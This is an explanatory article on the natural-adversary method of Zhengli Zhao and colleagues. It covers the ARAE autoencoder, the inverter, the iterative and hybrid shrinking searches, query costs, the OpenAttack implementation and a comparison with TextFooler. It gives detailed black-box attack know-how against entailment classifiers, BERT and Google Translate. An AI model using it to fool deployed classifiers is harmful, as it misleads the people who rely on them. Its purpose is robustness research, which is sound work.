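A classification experiment gives some evidence that codes carry meaning. The team trained SNLI classifiers with only part of the labels and used the remaining sentences, unlabelled, to train an autoencoder. With 28,000 labelled pairs, accuracy was 57.9% without the extra sentences, 59.9% with a plain autoencoder and 62.5% with an ARAE. These gains are modest, but they were similar with 59,000 and 120,000 labelled pairs. The ARAE also had less unlabelled text to learn from than the plain autoencoder, because the team gave it only sentences of fewer than 15 words.

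### Limits, and what text autoencoders do now

Jake Zhao and colleagues report that their model was quite sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as learning rates and layer sizes. They had tried it only on simple data, namely short sentences and black-and-white images of digits, and they considered longer documents an open problem.

Later work has far surpassed these reconstruction results. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, adapted small pretrained language models to encode texts of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words, and reproduced up to 97.4% of news texts word for word. Their best model's codes are also far larger, with about 229,000 numbers against the ARAE's 300. Such large codes aren't strictly necessary, though. Kuratov and colleagues, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens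 into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), packed texts of 1,568 tokens into one input vector of a language model, with near-perfect reconstruction.

A smooth latent space has been harder to achieve, and Pathak and colleagues still report a tension between faithful reconstruction, compression and smoothness. In experiments with *DiLaDiff* (2026), a language model that generates text from latent codes, larger codes made the original words easier to recover but didn't necessarily improve the generated text. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues fitted single vectors from which a language model reproduced more than 1,400 tokens on average without a mistake. When they put such a vector in front of the text it encoded, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely at tasks that required a written answer.

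## How does the inverter take a sentence back to the noise space?

The search starts from the noise vector $z'$ that corresponds to a sentence's code, but a trained ARAE has no network that maps codes back to noise. The generator's inverse has no formula either, so Zhengli Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter to approximate it.

The inverter allows random vectors to be added in the noise space instead of to the code itself, which is preferable mostly for a geometric reason. The generator's input has 100 numbers, so the codes it can produce form a set of at most 100 dimensions inside the 300-dimensional code space, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. ARAE training pulls the codes of real sentences towards this sheet. A random step in the code space has, on average, only a third of its squared length in the 100 directions that run along the sheet. The rest leads off the sheet, towards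 codes that the decoder has had little training on. A step in the noise space always ends on the sheet, because the generator maps the result to a code.

The noise space also has a known scale, because Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, while the spread of the codes in each direction isn't fixed in advance. But equal steps in the noise space may not change the meaning equally, since the generator may stretch some directions more than others. The decoder may also cope with codes slightly off the sheet, because the ARAE recipe adds noise to codes during training. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues report no comparison between perturbing codes and perturbing noise vectors, so the case for perturbing noise vectors rests on argument alone.

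### The networks for text

| Network | Input | Output | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | sentence of up to 10 words | code, 300 numbers | convolutional, four layers |
| Inverter | code | noise vector, 100 numbers | feed-forward |
| Generator | noise vector | code | feed-forward |
| Decoder | code | sentence | LSTM, one layer of 300 units |

Jake Zhao and colleagues used an LSTM as the encoder. Zhengli Zhao's team replaced it with a convolutional network, which detects patterns in a few neighbouring words at a time. The windows are five positions wide in two layers and three in another. They move two positions at a time, so each layer has about half as many positions as the one before it, and later layers combine information from longer stretches of the sentence. The paper lists four filter counts (300, 500, 700 and 1,000) but only three window widths and three strides. The 300 may be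 the length of the word vectors that enter the first layer.

The team switched to a convolutional encoder because it gave more coherent sentences, though they give no figures for this. They kept the LSTM decoder because it worked well. The original ARAE's reconstruction losses and neighbour tests don't directly apply to the system that searches for adversaries, because the ten-word limit should make reconstruction easier and the new encoder may arrange its codes differently.

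The encoder, decoder, generator and critic are trained first, and then the inverter is trained with the other networks fixed. The image version has no encoder, so its inverter takes its input from the critic's last hidden layer, which contains useful features condensed from the image. In the text version, the encoder's code supplies these features, and a small feed-forward inverter is enough. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues remark that they had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to avoid failures such as collapse. The text inverter can't destabilise the generator because it is trained last, but if it is too small it will map codes to the wrong noise vectors.

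### What the inverter's training rewards

In the published version, the inverter for text minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\|G(I(E(x))) - E(x)\big\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(z,\; I(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term measures the distance between a real sentence's code and the code reconstructed from its noise vector. For example, the inverter turns the code of "The man is walking his dog" into a noise vector, and the generator turns this vector into a new code. Because every step is continuous, training can pass the gradient back through the fixed generator to the inverter.

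For images, the same term compares the original picture with the regenerated one. The text version compares codes instead of sentences, which avoids differentiating through word choices but leaves the decoder out of the inverter's training. An inverter can therefore have a low loss even if the decoder turns the new code into a different sentence. A small error in the code may be harmless in one direction and replace a word in another, but the loss is the same for both.

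In the second term, the generator turns a random noise vector $z$ into a code, and the inverter turns that code back into a noise vector. The first term alone would let the inverter return any noise vector that reproduces the code, even one unlike those the generator was trained on. A Gaussian vector of 100 numbers almost always has a length close to 10, the square root of 100. If the inverter returned a vector of length 50, the generator might still produce the right code from it, but the search would then explore a region where the generator was never trained.

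### Euclidean distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence

In the first version of the paper, from October 2017, the second term was $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\|I(G(z)) - z\|$, the Euclidean distance between the original noise vector and the recovered one, with a weight $\lambda$. The published version keeps a Euclidean distance for images but uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for text. This measures how much two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ differ, by comparing each with their mixture $m = (p+q)/2$:

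$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{m(z)}\,dz.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and $\log 2$ if they don't overlap.

The Euclidean distance is small only if the inverter recovers each particular noise vector, while the divergence is small whenever the returned vectors look like Gaussian noise as a group. Suppose an inverter returned $-z$ for every code that the generator had made from $z$. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the returned vectors would have exactly the right distribution, and their divergence from the original noise would be 0. The Euclidean distance would be $2\|z\|$, or about 20. With the divergence, therefore, only the first term makes the inverter match each code with a suitable vector.

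This looser requirement has an advantage if the generator produces nearly the same code from several noise vectors. The inverter receives only the code, so it has to return one vector for all of them. The vector with the smallest average Euclidean distance usually lies between them, where the generator may produce a quite different code. Minimizing the divergence doesn't require an in-between vector. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues give no reason for the change and no results that compare the two.

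Their formula is also incomplete, because it applies the divergence to two single vectors, $z$ and $I(G(z))$, rather than to distributions. PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.js_divergence*, a standard implementation, compares lists of probabilities, whereas a noise vector contains negative numbers and doesn't sum to 1. An implementation therefore needs some conversion, such as treating a batch of vectors as a sample and fitting a Gaussian to it. If the conversion kept only the mean and spread, the divergence couldn't detect any other error in the inverter's output. The paper doesn't specify the conversion, but the code that Zhengli Zhao and colleagues released, whose text part builds on the ARAE's, should show which one they used.

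The published version also adds a description of the text networks and a faster search, and it changes how the pseudocode limits the random steps. In the first version, every element of a step lies between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, so a step of 100 elements is at least ten times as long as $r$. The published version applies these limits to the length of the step instead.

### Two ways to lose the original sentence

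Suppose one carries out the whole chain without adding any random step. The result is the sentence

$$x_0 = D(G(I(E(x)))).$$

Ideally $x_0$ is the same as $x$, but two errors can prevent this. The decoder may fail to recover the sentence even from its exact code, so that $D(E(x)) \neq x$. The generator may also return a code different from the encoder's, so that $G(z') \neq E(x)$, and the decoder may turn this code into a different sentence. Decoding both $E(x)$ and $G(z')$ would show how much each error contributes.

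Neither error is likely to be rare. The original ARAE had an average reconstruction loss of 2.19 on intact sentences, so the decoder gave the exact original a geometric mean probability of $e^{-2.19}$, or about 11%. Greedy decoding can return the original even when its probability is low, so the error rate may be well below 89%, and the shorter sentences here should reduce it further.

The inverter's error has two sources. The generator cannot produce every code, so some codes have no noise vector that reproduces them exactly. The inverter may also miss the best vector available. Even a small error can make the decoder produce a different sentence, and the neighbour tests by Shen and colleagues suggest that this sentence may not resemble the original.

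The paper's samples show signs of such losses. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues print five perturbations of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage." One keeps the electric guitar. In the other four, the man plays an acoustic guitar or an accordion, or plays with an electronic device or an elephant. All five add "is" and drop "on stage". If the random steps had caused these two changes, at least some of the five would probably keep the original wording. A simpler explanation is that the round trip had already turned the sentence into "A man is playing an electric guitar", and the steps changed only the rest. This is an inference from a handful of chosen samples, and the paper doesn't print the sentence decoded without perturbation, which would confirm it.

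### Fine-tuning the starting point

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues recognise that the inverter has to be accurate for the search to take place in the right neighbourhood. They report that fine-tuning the inverter's vector, with the GAN fixed, can further refine the adversarial examples. They give no figures for the improvement and don't describe the procedure, but the usual way is to treat the inverter's output as a first guess and improve it by gradient descent:

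$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\big\|G(z) - E(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion* (2023) notes, researchers have often used gradient-based optimisation to infer a GAN's latent vector for a given sample. It is compatible with a black-box attack, because the gradient comes from the attacker's own generator and the procedure sends no queries to the target classifier.

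Fine-tuning can reduce only part of the round-trip error. It can find a better noise vector than the inverter did, but it can't reach a code the generator can't produce, and it doesn't correct the decoder's errors. Running it too long may also move $z$ away from typical Gaussian noise, which the second term of the inverter's loss was meant to prevent.

### When a reconstruction error counts as an adversary

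The search compares the classifier's prediction on each decoded sentence with its prediction on the original $x$, not on $x_0$. If $f(x_0) \neq f(x)$, the starting point $z'$ already meets the condition for an adversary, at distance zero. The search never tests $z'$ itself, because it draws only steps of positive length. But the decoder's output is discrete, so very short steps will mostly decode to $x_0$ again, and the search will soon return $x_0$ as an adversary.

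This can happen even with a perfect classifier. For example, a premise about a man playing an electric guitar alone in his bedroom contradicts the hypothesis "A man playing an electric guitar on stage". If the round trip drops "on stage", the premise entails the new hypothesis, and the classifier correctly changes its answer from contradiction to entailment. The adversary distance would be close to zero, although the random step contributed nothing to the change.

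In other cases, $x_0$ has the same correct label as $x$, but the classifier gets it wrong. Such a sentence is worth finding and still fits the definition of a natural adversary. But its small distance from $z'$ is not evidence that the classifier is fragile around the original sentence, because the round trip changed the wording. The problem remains when $f(x_0) = f(x)$. The search then explores the neighbourhood of $x_0$, and if $x_0$ differs from $x$, the adversary distance leaves out the change that the round trip made.

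To control for reconstruction error, one can decode $z'$ without perturbing it before the search begins and submit the result, $x_0$, to the classifier, which takes one query per sentence. One can then discard the sentences whose prediction has already changed, or search for a decoded sentence $\tilde x$ with $f(\tilde x) \neq f(x_0)$, which compares two sentences from the same decoder. Reporting how often $x_0$ equals $x$, and how often the prediction stays the same, would show how serious the problem is. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues plot reconstructed points for the toy curve but report neither figure for sentences.

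The adversaries' distances are ambiguous evidence of whether many predictions changed before the search took any step. The first version reports average distances of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17 for the three entailment classifiers, with $\Delta r = 0.01$. In that version's pseudocode, each first-round step has 100 elements between 0.01 and 0.02, so its length is between 0.1 and 0.2. Averages in this range would mean that most searches ended in the first round. That could happen because many predictions had already changed, or because the steps were large enough to change the sentence. But the step lengths would cluster around 0.15, which doesn't fit an average of 0.12, so the pseudocode may not describe exactly what the team ran. If the limits applied to the length of the step rather than to each element, as in the published version, the averages lie 12 to 17 shells out, and immediate changes of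 prediction can't account for all the adversaries.

OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, includes its own later version of the method, which also omits the control. For SNLI, it encodes the hypothesis, inverts the code, adds noise and submits the decoded sentences, but it never decodes the unperturbed vector. It also loses words before encoding. It replaces any word outside the vocabulary with a placeholder, and it drops the last word of a ten-word hypothesis because a start marker takes up one of the ten places.

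For SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, OpenAttack skips the inverter and the search. It passes the sentence through the autoencoder once with noise switched on, cuts the output at the first full stop and deletes unknown words. If the classifier's prediction on the remaining text meets the attack's goal, OpenAttack returns that text as a successful attack. Every adversary produced this way is a noisy reconstruction. A programmer left the comment "Something maybe wrong here" above the step in the code.

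## How do the iterative and the hybrid shrinking search work?

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues search the noise space around $z'$ in a fixed order for the nearest vector whose decoded sentence changes the classifier's prediction, whereas OpenAttack's shortcut for film reviews takes whatever sentence a noisy reconstruction produces. They give pseudocode for two procedures. Iterative search moves outward from $z'$ in thin layers until it finds an adversary. Hybrid shrinking search samples a wide range first and then narrows it. They added this second procedure in the published version of the paper and describe it as four times faster.

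Both searches work in rounds. Each round tests $N$ noise vectors from a shell around $z'$, at distances greater than an inner radius $l$ and no greater than an outer radius $r$. The search creates each vector by adding a random step $\epsilon$ with a length in that range to $z'$, then decodes the vector into a sentence and submits it to the classifier. The vector is a hit if the prediction differs from $f(x)$, and a round with no hits is a miss.

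For text, the team used $N = 100$ vectors per round and a shell width of $\Delta r = 0.01$. For images, the first version of the paper gives the same width but 5,000 vectors per round.

### Iterative search

1. Submit the original sentence and record $f(x)$. Compute $z'$ and set $r = 0$.
2. Test $N$ vectors from the shell $(r, r + \Delta r]$.
3. If there is no hit, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2.
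4. Otherwise, return the hit closest to $z'$.

The search finishes a round even after an early hit, because a later vector in the same shell may be closer. Since all the earlier shells produced only misses, the search returns the nearest adversary among all the vectors it has tested. However, it spends only one round on each shell.

The first version limits each element of $\epsilon$, which would have made the steps longer and fixed their direction. If all 100 elements lie between 0.10 and 0.11, every step points within about two degrees of the diagonal where all elements are equal, so the search follows a single ray out of $z'$. The published version limits only the length of $\epsilon$, so a step can point in any direction.

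### Hybrid shrinking search

Iterative search samples every shell between $z'$ and the nearest adversary it can find, and all but the last are empty. In the first version, the team already suggested finding a rough upper bound with fewer samples and then searching more finely below it. The hybrid search does this in two stages. It also needs a starting value for the outer radius $r$ and a limit $B$ on consecutive misses, but the paper gives neither value.

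The shrinking stage goes as follows.

1. Set $l = 0$ and $r$ to its starting value.
2. Test $N$ vectors from the whole range $(l, r]$.
3. After a hit, store the closest one, set $r$ to its distance from $z'$, and set $l$ back to 0.
4. After a miss, move $l$ to the midpoint of the range, $(l + r)/2$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrower than $\Delta r$.

The stepping stage then works inward from $r$.

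6. Test $N$ vectors from the shell of width $\Delta r$ just inside $r$.
7. After a hit, store the closest one, set $r$ to its distance, and set the count of misses to 0.
8. After a miss, reduce $r$ by $\Delta r$ and add 1 to the count.
9. Repeat from step 6 until the count reaches $B$ or $r$ reaches 0. Return the last hit stored.

Every round tests the same number of vectors, so a narrower range is sampled more densely. If 100 radii are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each stretch of 0.01 contains one vector on average, whereas iterative search tests 100 vectors in a stretch of that width.

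Step 4 resembles bisection, which locates a crossing point by repeatedly halving an interval and testing the midpoint to see which half contains the crossing. Here the search samples the whole range, so a miss gives no reason to prefer either half, yet the search always discards the half closer to $z'$. This makes sense if adversaries become more common with distance from $z'$, because the best place to look is then just inside the nearest one found so far, but the method does not guarantee that they do. *AdvExpander* (2020), a later attack that lengthens sentences by inserting modifiers, describes Zhengli Zhao's method as searching nearby "with heuristic rules" and says the search strategy could be improved.

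### A worked example

Suppose a sentence has adversaries only at distances greater than 0.26 from $z'$, and they are rare at first, with 3% of the vectors at distances between 0.26 and 0.27 changing the prediction. These numbers are invented, but $\Delta r = 0.01$ and $N = 100$ are the paper's settings for text.

Iterative search goes through 26 empty shells, from $(0, 0.01]$ to $(0.25, 0.26]$. In the 27th shell, $(0.26, 0.27]$, 100 vectors should include about three hits. The chance of getting none is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so the search almost always stops there and returns the closest hit, for example at 0.262.

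Suppose the hybrid search starts with a range of 1 and $B = 3$, and its first four rounds produce hits at 0.61, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.27. The run could then go as follows.

| Round | Range sampled | Closest hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1] | 0.61 | $r = 0.61$ |
| 2 | (0, 0.61] | 0.38 | $r = 0.38$ |
| 3 | (0, 0.38] | 0.30 | $r = 0.30$ |
| 4 | (0, 0.30] | 0.27 | $r = 0.27$ |
| 5 | (0, 0.27] | none | $l = 0.135$ |
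| 6 | (0.135, 0.27] | none | $l = 0.203$ |
| 7 | (0.203, 0.27] | none | $l = 0.236$ |
| 8 | (0.236, 0.27] | none | $l = 0.253$ |
| 9 | (0.253, 0.27] | none | $l = 0.262$, range narrower than 0.01 |
| 10 | (0.26, 0.27] | 0.262 | $r = 0.262$, count 0 |
| 11 | (0.252, 0.262] | none | count 1 |
| 12 | (0.242, 0.252] | none | count 2 |
| 13 | (0.232, 0.242] | none | count 3, stop |

The shrinking stage ends after round 9. The hybrid search returns the same distance as iterative search, 0.262, after 13 rounds instead of 27.

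The exact number of rounds depends on luck. If the radii spread evenly over each range, rounds 5 to 9 together test about 115 vectors beyond 0.26, more than the 100 in round 10, so one of those rounds, most likely 8 or 9, could quite normally find an adversary. Suppose round 9 had found one at 0.264. Step 3 would have set $l$ back to 0, and the search would have needed five more rounds of halving, from $(0, 0.264]$ to $(0.248, 0.264]$, and then at least three steps inward, for a total of at least 17 rounds. About 15 rounds is a fair expectation for this example.

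### Where random vectors land in 100 dimensions

The example assumes that radii are spread evenly over the range, which isn't true of points picked uniformly from the space itself. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power $d$, so in the 100-dimensional noise space, a fraction $s^{100}$ of a ball of radius 1 lies within distance $s$ of the centre.

| Distance from the centre | Share of the ball's volume within it |
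|---|---|
| 0.50 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 0.90 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 37% |

Almost two thirds of the volume lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius.

A program can choose the direction of a step by drawing a Gaussian vector and dividing it by its length. It then has to choose the step's length $\rho$, and there are two obvious ways to do so from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

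$$\rho = l + u\,(r - l) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho = \big(l^{100} + u\,(r^{100} - l^{100})\big)^{1/100}.$$

The formula on the left makes every length equally likely, while the one on the right samples uniformly from the shell's volume, which pushes nearly all the lengths towards $r$.

The choice hardly matters for iterative search, because each shell is only 0.01 wide. In the 27th shell, drawing by volume would put half of the vectors beyond 0.268 instead of 0.265.

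The drawing method matters a great deal for the hybrid search. With drawing by volume, the closest of 100 vectors from the range $(0, 1]$ would typically lie at about 0.95. The chance that any one vector lands within 0.61 is about $3 \times 10^{-22}$, so the first row of the worked example would be practically impossible. Even if every tested vector were an adversary, each round would reduce $r$ by only about 5%. Getting from 1 to 0.27 would take about 25 rounds, nearly as many as iterative search needs for its entire run, before the halving even began. The problem is milder in the digit-image experiments. With noise vectors of 64 numbers and 5,000 vectors per round, the closest vector would lie at about 0.87.

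The pseudocode only requires lengths "within" the range and doesn't specify their distribution. The reported speed-up suggests that Zhengli Zhao and colleagues didn't sample by volume from a wide range, because the shrinking stage would then have been slow. But they could have sampled by volume and still achieved the speed-up if the starting range was not much larger than the typical adversary distance. Anyone reproducing the search should check the released code for the distribution of lengths, the value of $B$ and the starting range.

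OpenAttack takes a third approach in its SNLI version. It draws each element of the step evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, so the step lies in a cube instead of a shell. This may look like a search of the immediate neighbourhood of $z'$, but a cube has the same geometry as a ball in this respect. If the noise vectors have 100 elements, as in the paper, the length of a step is close to

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{100/3} \approx 0.29$$

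and almost never falls outside the range from 0.25 to 0.33. After a miss, the program doubles the width of the cube, so the typical length goes from 0.29 to 0.58 and then to 1.2, 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2. Each round tests only ten vectors, and the program returns the closest hit or gives up after the sixth round. It has practically no chance of testing a vector at a distance of 0.1 or 0.4. By the sixth round, a step is nearly as long as a typical noise vector, so the decoded sentence may have little in common with the original.

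### Is either search guaranteed to find an adversary?

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues state that their searches are "guaranteed to find an adversary" and that the distance of this adversary is an upper bound on the distance of the optimal one. The bound is sound, but finding an adversary depends on several conditions.

The search can succeed only if some region of the noise space decodes to sentences that the classifier labels differently from the original. The region must have some volume, because random samples never hit an isolated point. If a classifier returns "contradiction" for every hypothesis, there is no such region, and iterative search would run forever because it stops only when it finds an adversary. The same could happen in the translation experiments, where the team looked for English sentences whose German translation contains a chosen word. They chose "stehen" ("to stand"),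 which is common in descriptions of scenes. If they had chosen "Steuererklärung" ("tax return"), a generator trained only on image captions might never have produced a suitable sentence.

Even if there is such a region, iterative search may pass it. Let $p_k$ be the share of vectors in the $k$-th shell that are hits, under whatever distribution the search draws from. The probability that the search never finds an adversary is

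$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_k)^N.$$

This product is zero only if some $p_k$ equals 1 or the sum of all the $p_k$ is infinite. If adversaries exist only up to some maximum distance, the sum has finitely many non-zero terms, so the search may miss them all unless they fill an entire shell. For example, if they make up 0.1% of each of 20 shells and occur nowhere else, the search tests 2,000 vectors in those shells and has a probability of $0.999^{2000}$, or about 14%, of missing every adversary and continuing outward forever.

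The guarantee does hold if hits remain common at any distance, for instance because a fixed share of directions eventually leads to sentences with a different prediction. This is plausible for an ordinary entailment classifier and a generator with varied output. But a hit far out would hardly be a natural adversary. A typical noise vector has a length of about 10, and a random step is nearly perpendicular to it, so a step of length 7 produces a vector of length $\sqrt{100 + 49} \approx 12.2$. Only about one Gaussian vector in a thousand is that long. The generator has had little training on such vectors and even less on those farther out.

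Unlike iterative search, the hybrid search always stops, but it can stop without an adversary. It needs a region of adversaries inside the starting range, and at least one of its samples has to land there. Suppose the starting range is 1 and every round is a miss. Step 4 then moves the lower limit towards 1, away from the original sentence:

$$(0, 1],\ (0.5, 1],\ (0.75, 1],\ (0.875, 1],\ \ldots,\ (0.984, 1].$$

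After these seven rounds, the range is narrower than $\Delta r$. With $B = 3$, the stepping stage tests the three shells between 0.97 and 1, then stops. The pseudocode then returns the stored adversary, although no round has stored one. A working program needs an extra rule for this case, such as doubling the starting range and beginning again. A very wide starting range would be more likely to contain adversaries, but it would also spread the first round's vectors more thinly.

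### Why the distance found is only an upper bound

If the decoder and the classifier always give the same output for the same input, the distance of any adversary a search returns can't be smaller than the minimum over all adversaries, however the search draws its samples. If the decoder chose words at random, the same vector could produce an adversary in one round and the original sentence in the next, so there would be no fixed minimum.

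The bound can be loose even if the search runs as intended. Suppose the prediction changes across a flat boundary at a distance of 0.05 from $z'$. A step just over 0.05 long would cross the boundary if it pointed straight at it. But in 100 dimensions, a random step typically covers only about a tenth of its length in any one direction, so even a random step of length 0.10 crosses the boundary less than once in a million tries.

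Iterative search with 100 vectors per shell would therefore typically continue to a distance of about 0.18 before finding an adversary, more than three times the true minimum. Testing 5,000 vectors per shell would reduce this only to about 0.14. Real boundaries are less regular, because the decoder jumps from one sentence to another, but the search has the same difficulty whenever the nearest adversaries lie in a narrow range of directions. Gradient-based attacks need far fewer attempts, partly because the gradient shows which direction to search. The team concede that their method is less efficient, but point out that it searches the compact noise space instead of the much larger input space.

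The hybrid search can also miss adversaries that iterative search would almost certainly find. Suppose the worked example also has a small pocket of adversaries between 0.05 and 0.06, where 5% of the vectors change the prediction. Iterative search reaches it in the sixth shell, tests 100 vectors there, and has an over 99% chance of finding an adversary.

In the hybrid run, only rounds 1 to 5 include the pocket. If the radii are spread evenly, these rounds place about 12 vectors in it, with about a 53% chance that all of them miss. After round 5, the lower limit moves to 0.135, and the search doesn't go below that again unless the shrinking stage finds another hit. The stepping stage works inward from 0.27 but stops at 0.232 after three misses. The search then returns the adversary at 0.262, nearly five times as far away as the pocket. If the vectors were instead spread evenly through the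 volume, the first five rounds would have almost no chance of testing the pocket.

Increasing $B$ would help only if it were at least 21, because the stepping stage would have to continue through 20 empty shells to get from 0.262 down to the pocket. The first hit in the pocket would come in about round 31 and reset the count of misses, so the search would continue inward until $r$ reached 0, after about 37 rounds in total. Iterative search needs six rounds to find the same pocket. It would take less computation to run iterative search through the first few shells before starting the hybrid search, which would catch most pockets of this size close to $z'$.

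## How many queries does the search need?

The cost of iterative search grows with every shell it passes through. Each round uses $N$ queries, so finding an adversary at distance $\Delta z$ takes about

$$Q_{\text{iterative}} \approx N \cdot \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta r}$$

queries, plus one for the original sentence. With the text settings, $N = 100$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$, this comes to 10,000 queries per unit of distance. With the image settings, where $N$ is 5,000, it comes to 500,000.

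The hybrid search also uses $N$ queries per round, but the number of rounds depends much less on distance. If $h$ rounds of the shrinking stage produce hits, the last of them at distance $r$, and the search then halves the range $k$ times and takes $s$ steps inward, the cost is

$$Q_{\text{hybrid}} = N\,(h + k + s), \qquad k = \lfloor \log_2(r/\Delta r) \rfloor + 1.$$

Doubling the distance doubles the cost of iterative search but adds only one round of halving to the hybrid search.

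Zhengli Zhao and colleagues report no query counts. The query figures in this table are calculated from the average adversary distances they give for three entailment classifiers on 1,260 test sentences and for two digit classifiers on 100 test images.

| Target classifier | Average $\Delta z$ | Queries, iterative | Queries, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, averaged word vectors | 0.12 | 1,200 | 1,200–1,500 |
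| Entailment, LSTM | 0.14 | 1,400 | 1,200–1,500 |
| Entailment, TreeLSTM (follows the parse of the sentence) | 0.26 | 2,600 | 1,300–1,700 |
| Digits, random forest | 1.24 | 620,000 | 75,000–105,000 |
| Digits, LeNet (a small convolutional network) | 1.61 | 805,000 | 80,000–115,000 |

The figures in the hybrid column depend on assumptions about the starting range and the miss limit $B$, which are both unpublished. The lower figures are for a search that has four rounds with hits, uninterrupted halving and four steps inward, as in the worked example. The higher figures are for a search in which a hit in the last round of halving restarts the halving.

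The iterative column also has a weakness, because it uses distances measured with the hybrid search, and iterative search might have stopped at different ones. The first version of the paper used only iterative search, and its highest average distance for text was 0.17, which would mean 1,700 queries instead of 2,600.

At the shortest distances, the hybrid search saves no queries, because its fixed rounds use as many as the 12 shells it skips. In the worked example, with adversaries beyond 0.26, it is expected to use about 1,500 queries, compared with 2,700 for iterative search. At the distances in the digit experiments, it would use roughly a sixth to a tenth as many queries as iterative search. Iterative search on all 100 digits and both classifiers would have taken about 142 million queries.

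### The fourfold speedup

Zhengli Zhao's team observed a speedup of about four times with the hybrid search, "while achieving similar results". The calculated speedup is smaller than this for text and larger for images. They don't state which task their figure is for, or whether it refers to queries, rounds or seconds.

On images, a larger $B$ would be enough to explain the figure. With $B = 19$ instead of 3, a search for an adversary at 1.24 would take 31 rounds, a quarter of the 124 that iterative search needs.

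On text, a fourfold saving in queries is hard to reach. At 0.26, even the shortest possible hybrid run takes seven rounds: one with a hit, five of halving and one step inward. Iterative search takes 26, so the saving is slightly less than fourfold, and a real hybrid run would rarely be so short. However, the team describe the hybrid search as finding its upper bounds with fewer samples. If they meant a smaller $N$ than iterative search used, the saving on text could be larger.

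### Queries that a cache avoids

These estimates count one query per noise vector, as the pseudocode does. But many noise vectors decode to the same sentence, especially close to $z'$. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker can store the prediction for each decoded sentence and submit only new sentences. If 2,600 vectors decoded to a hypothetical 150 different sentences, the search would need 150 queries. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues don't report how many different sentences their searches produced, so the real saving could be much larger or smaller. Storing predictions would help far less for images, because nearly every new noise vector changes at least a few pixels.

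A cache also lets the attacker reduce the distance to an adversary without further queries. Once the search finds that "The person is walking a dog" changes the prediction, the attacker can look on their own computer for a closer noise vector that decodes to the same sentence.

Most of the queries go toward finding a near adversary rather than just any adversary. In the worked example, the hybrid search found its first adversary after 100 queries, at a distance of 0.61. The other 1,200 queries only reduced the distance to 0.262.

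Training the networks adds computation but no queries, and one training run can serve many targets. The team used the same generator and inverter against all three entailment classifiers and Google Translate. Each noise vector must still pass through the generator and decoder, even if its sentence is already cached.

Whether queries or computation matter more depends on who runs the target model. A researcher who trained the classifier can run a few thousand short sentences through it with little computation. With Google Translate, every query is a call to another company's server. The team used iterative search for their translation examples, so without a cache each example took at least 100 calls, and over 1,000 if the distances were similar to those for entailment.

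### Word substitution with access to probabilities

The main alternative to a latent search is to replace words with near-synonyms. Query counts for such attacks are comparable only if the attacker sees the same kind of output from the classifier. *SEP-Attack* (2026) distinguishes the soft-label setting, where the attacker receives a probability for each class, from the hard-label setting, where it receives only the predicted label. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) uses "black-box" for attacks that receive a probability with each prediction, but notes that some researchers call them "grey-box".

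An attacker who sees the classifier's probabilities can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose that deleting "walking" from "The man is walking his dog" lowers the probability of contradiction from 95% to 60%. The label is still "contradiction", but the attacker learns that the word matters. An attacker who sees only labels learns only that deleting "walking" wasn't enough. Zhengli Zhao's search sees only labels, and it uses a failed attempt only to move on to another range.

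*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses the classifier's probabilities throughout. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the deletion changes the probabilities. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 synonyms. It discards those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate sentence encoder, and submits the rest to the classifier. If one of them changes the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

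On SNLI, TextFooler needed an average of 57 to 60 queries per example, depending on the classifier. Against BERT, a pretrained language model then among the strongest classifiers, it reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words, or about one and a half words in an eight-word hypothesis. Iterative search needs an estimated 20 to 45 times as many queries as TextFooler. A cache might close much of that gap, but TextFooler also has the advantage of access to the classifier's probabilities.

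TextFooler's figures depend partly on which substitutions it allows. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several search algorithms on the same sets of permitted substitutions, to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the substitutions. Some of its success rates for BERT on SNLI, with no limit on queries, are listed below, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

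| Source of substitutes | Greedy search | Beam search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors adjusted to group synonyms | 19.8% (7) | 20.1% (18) | 20.1% (1,248) |
| WordNet, a dictionary database | 49.6% (19) | 52.6% (49) | 51.9% (975) |
| HowNet, a database of units of meaning | 87.3% (77) | 89.4% (125) | 89.1% (398) |

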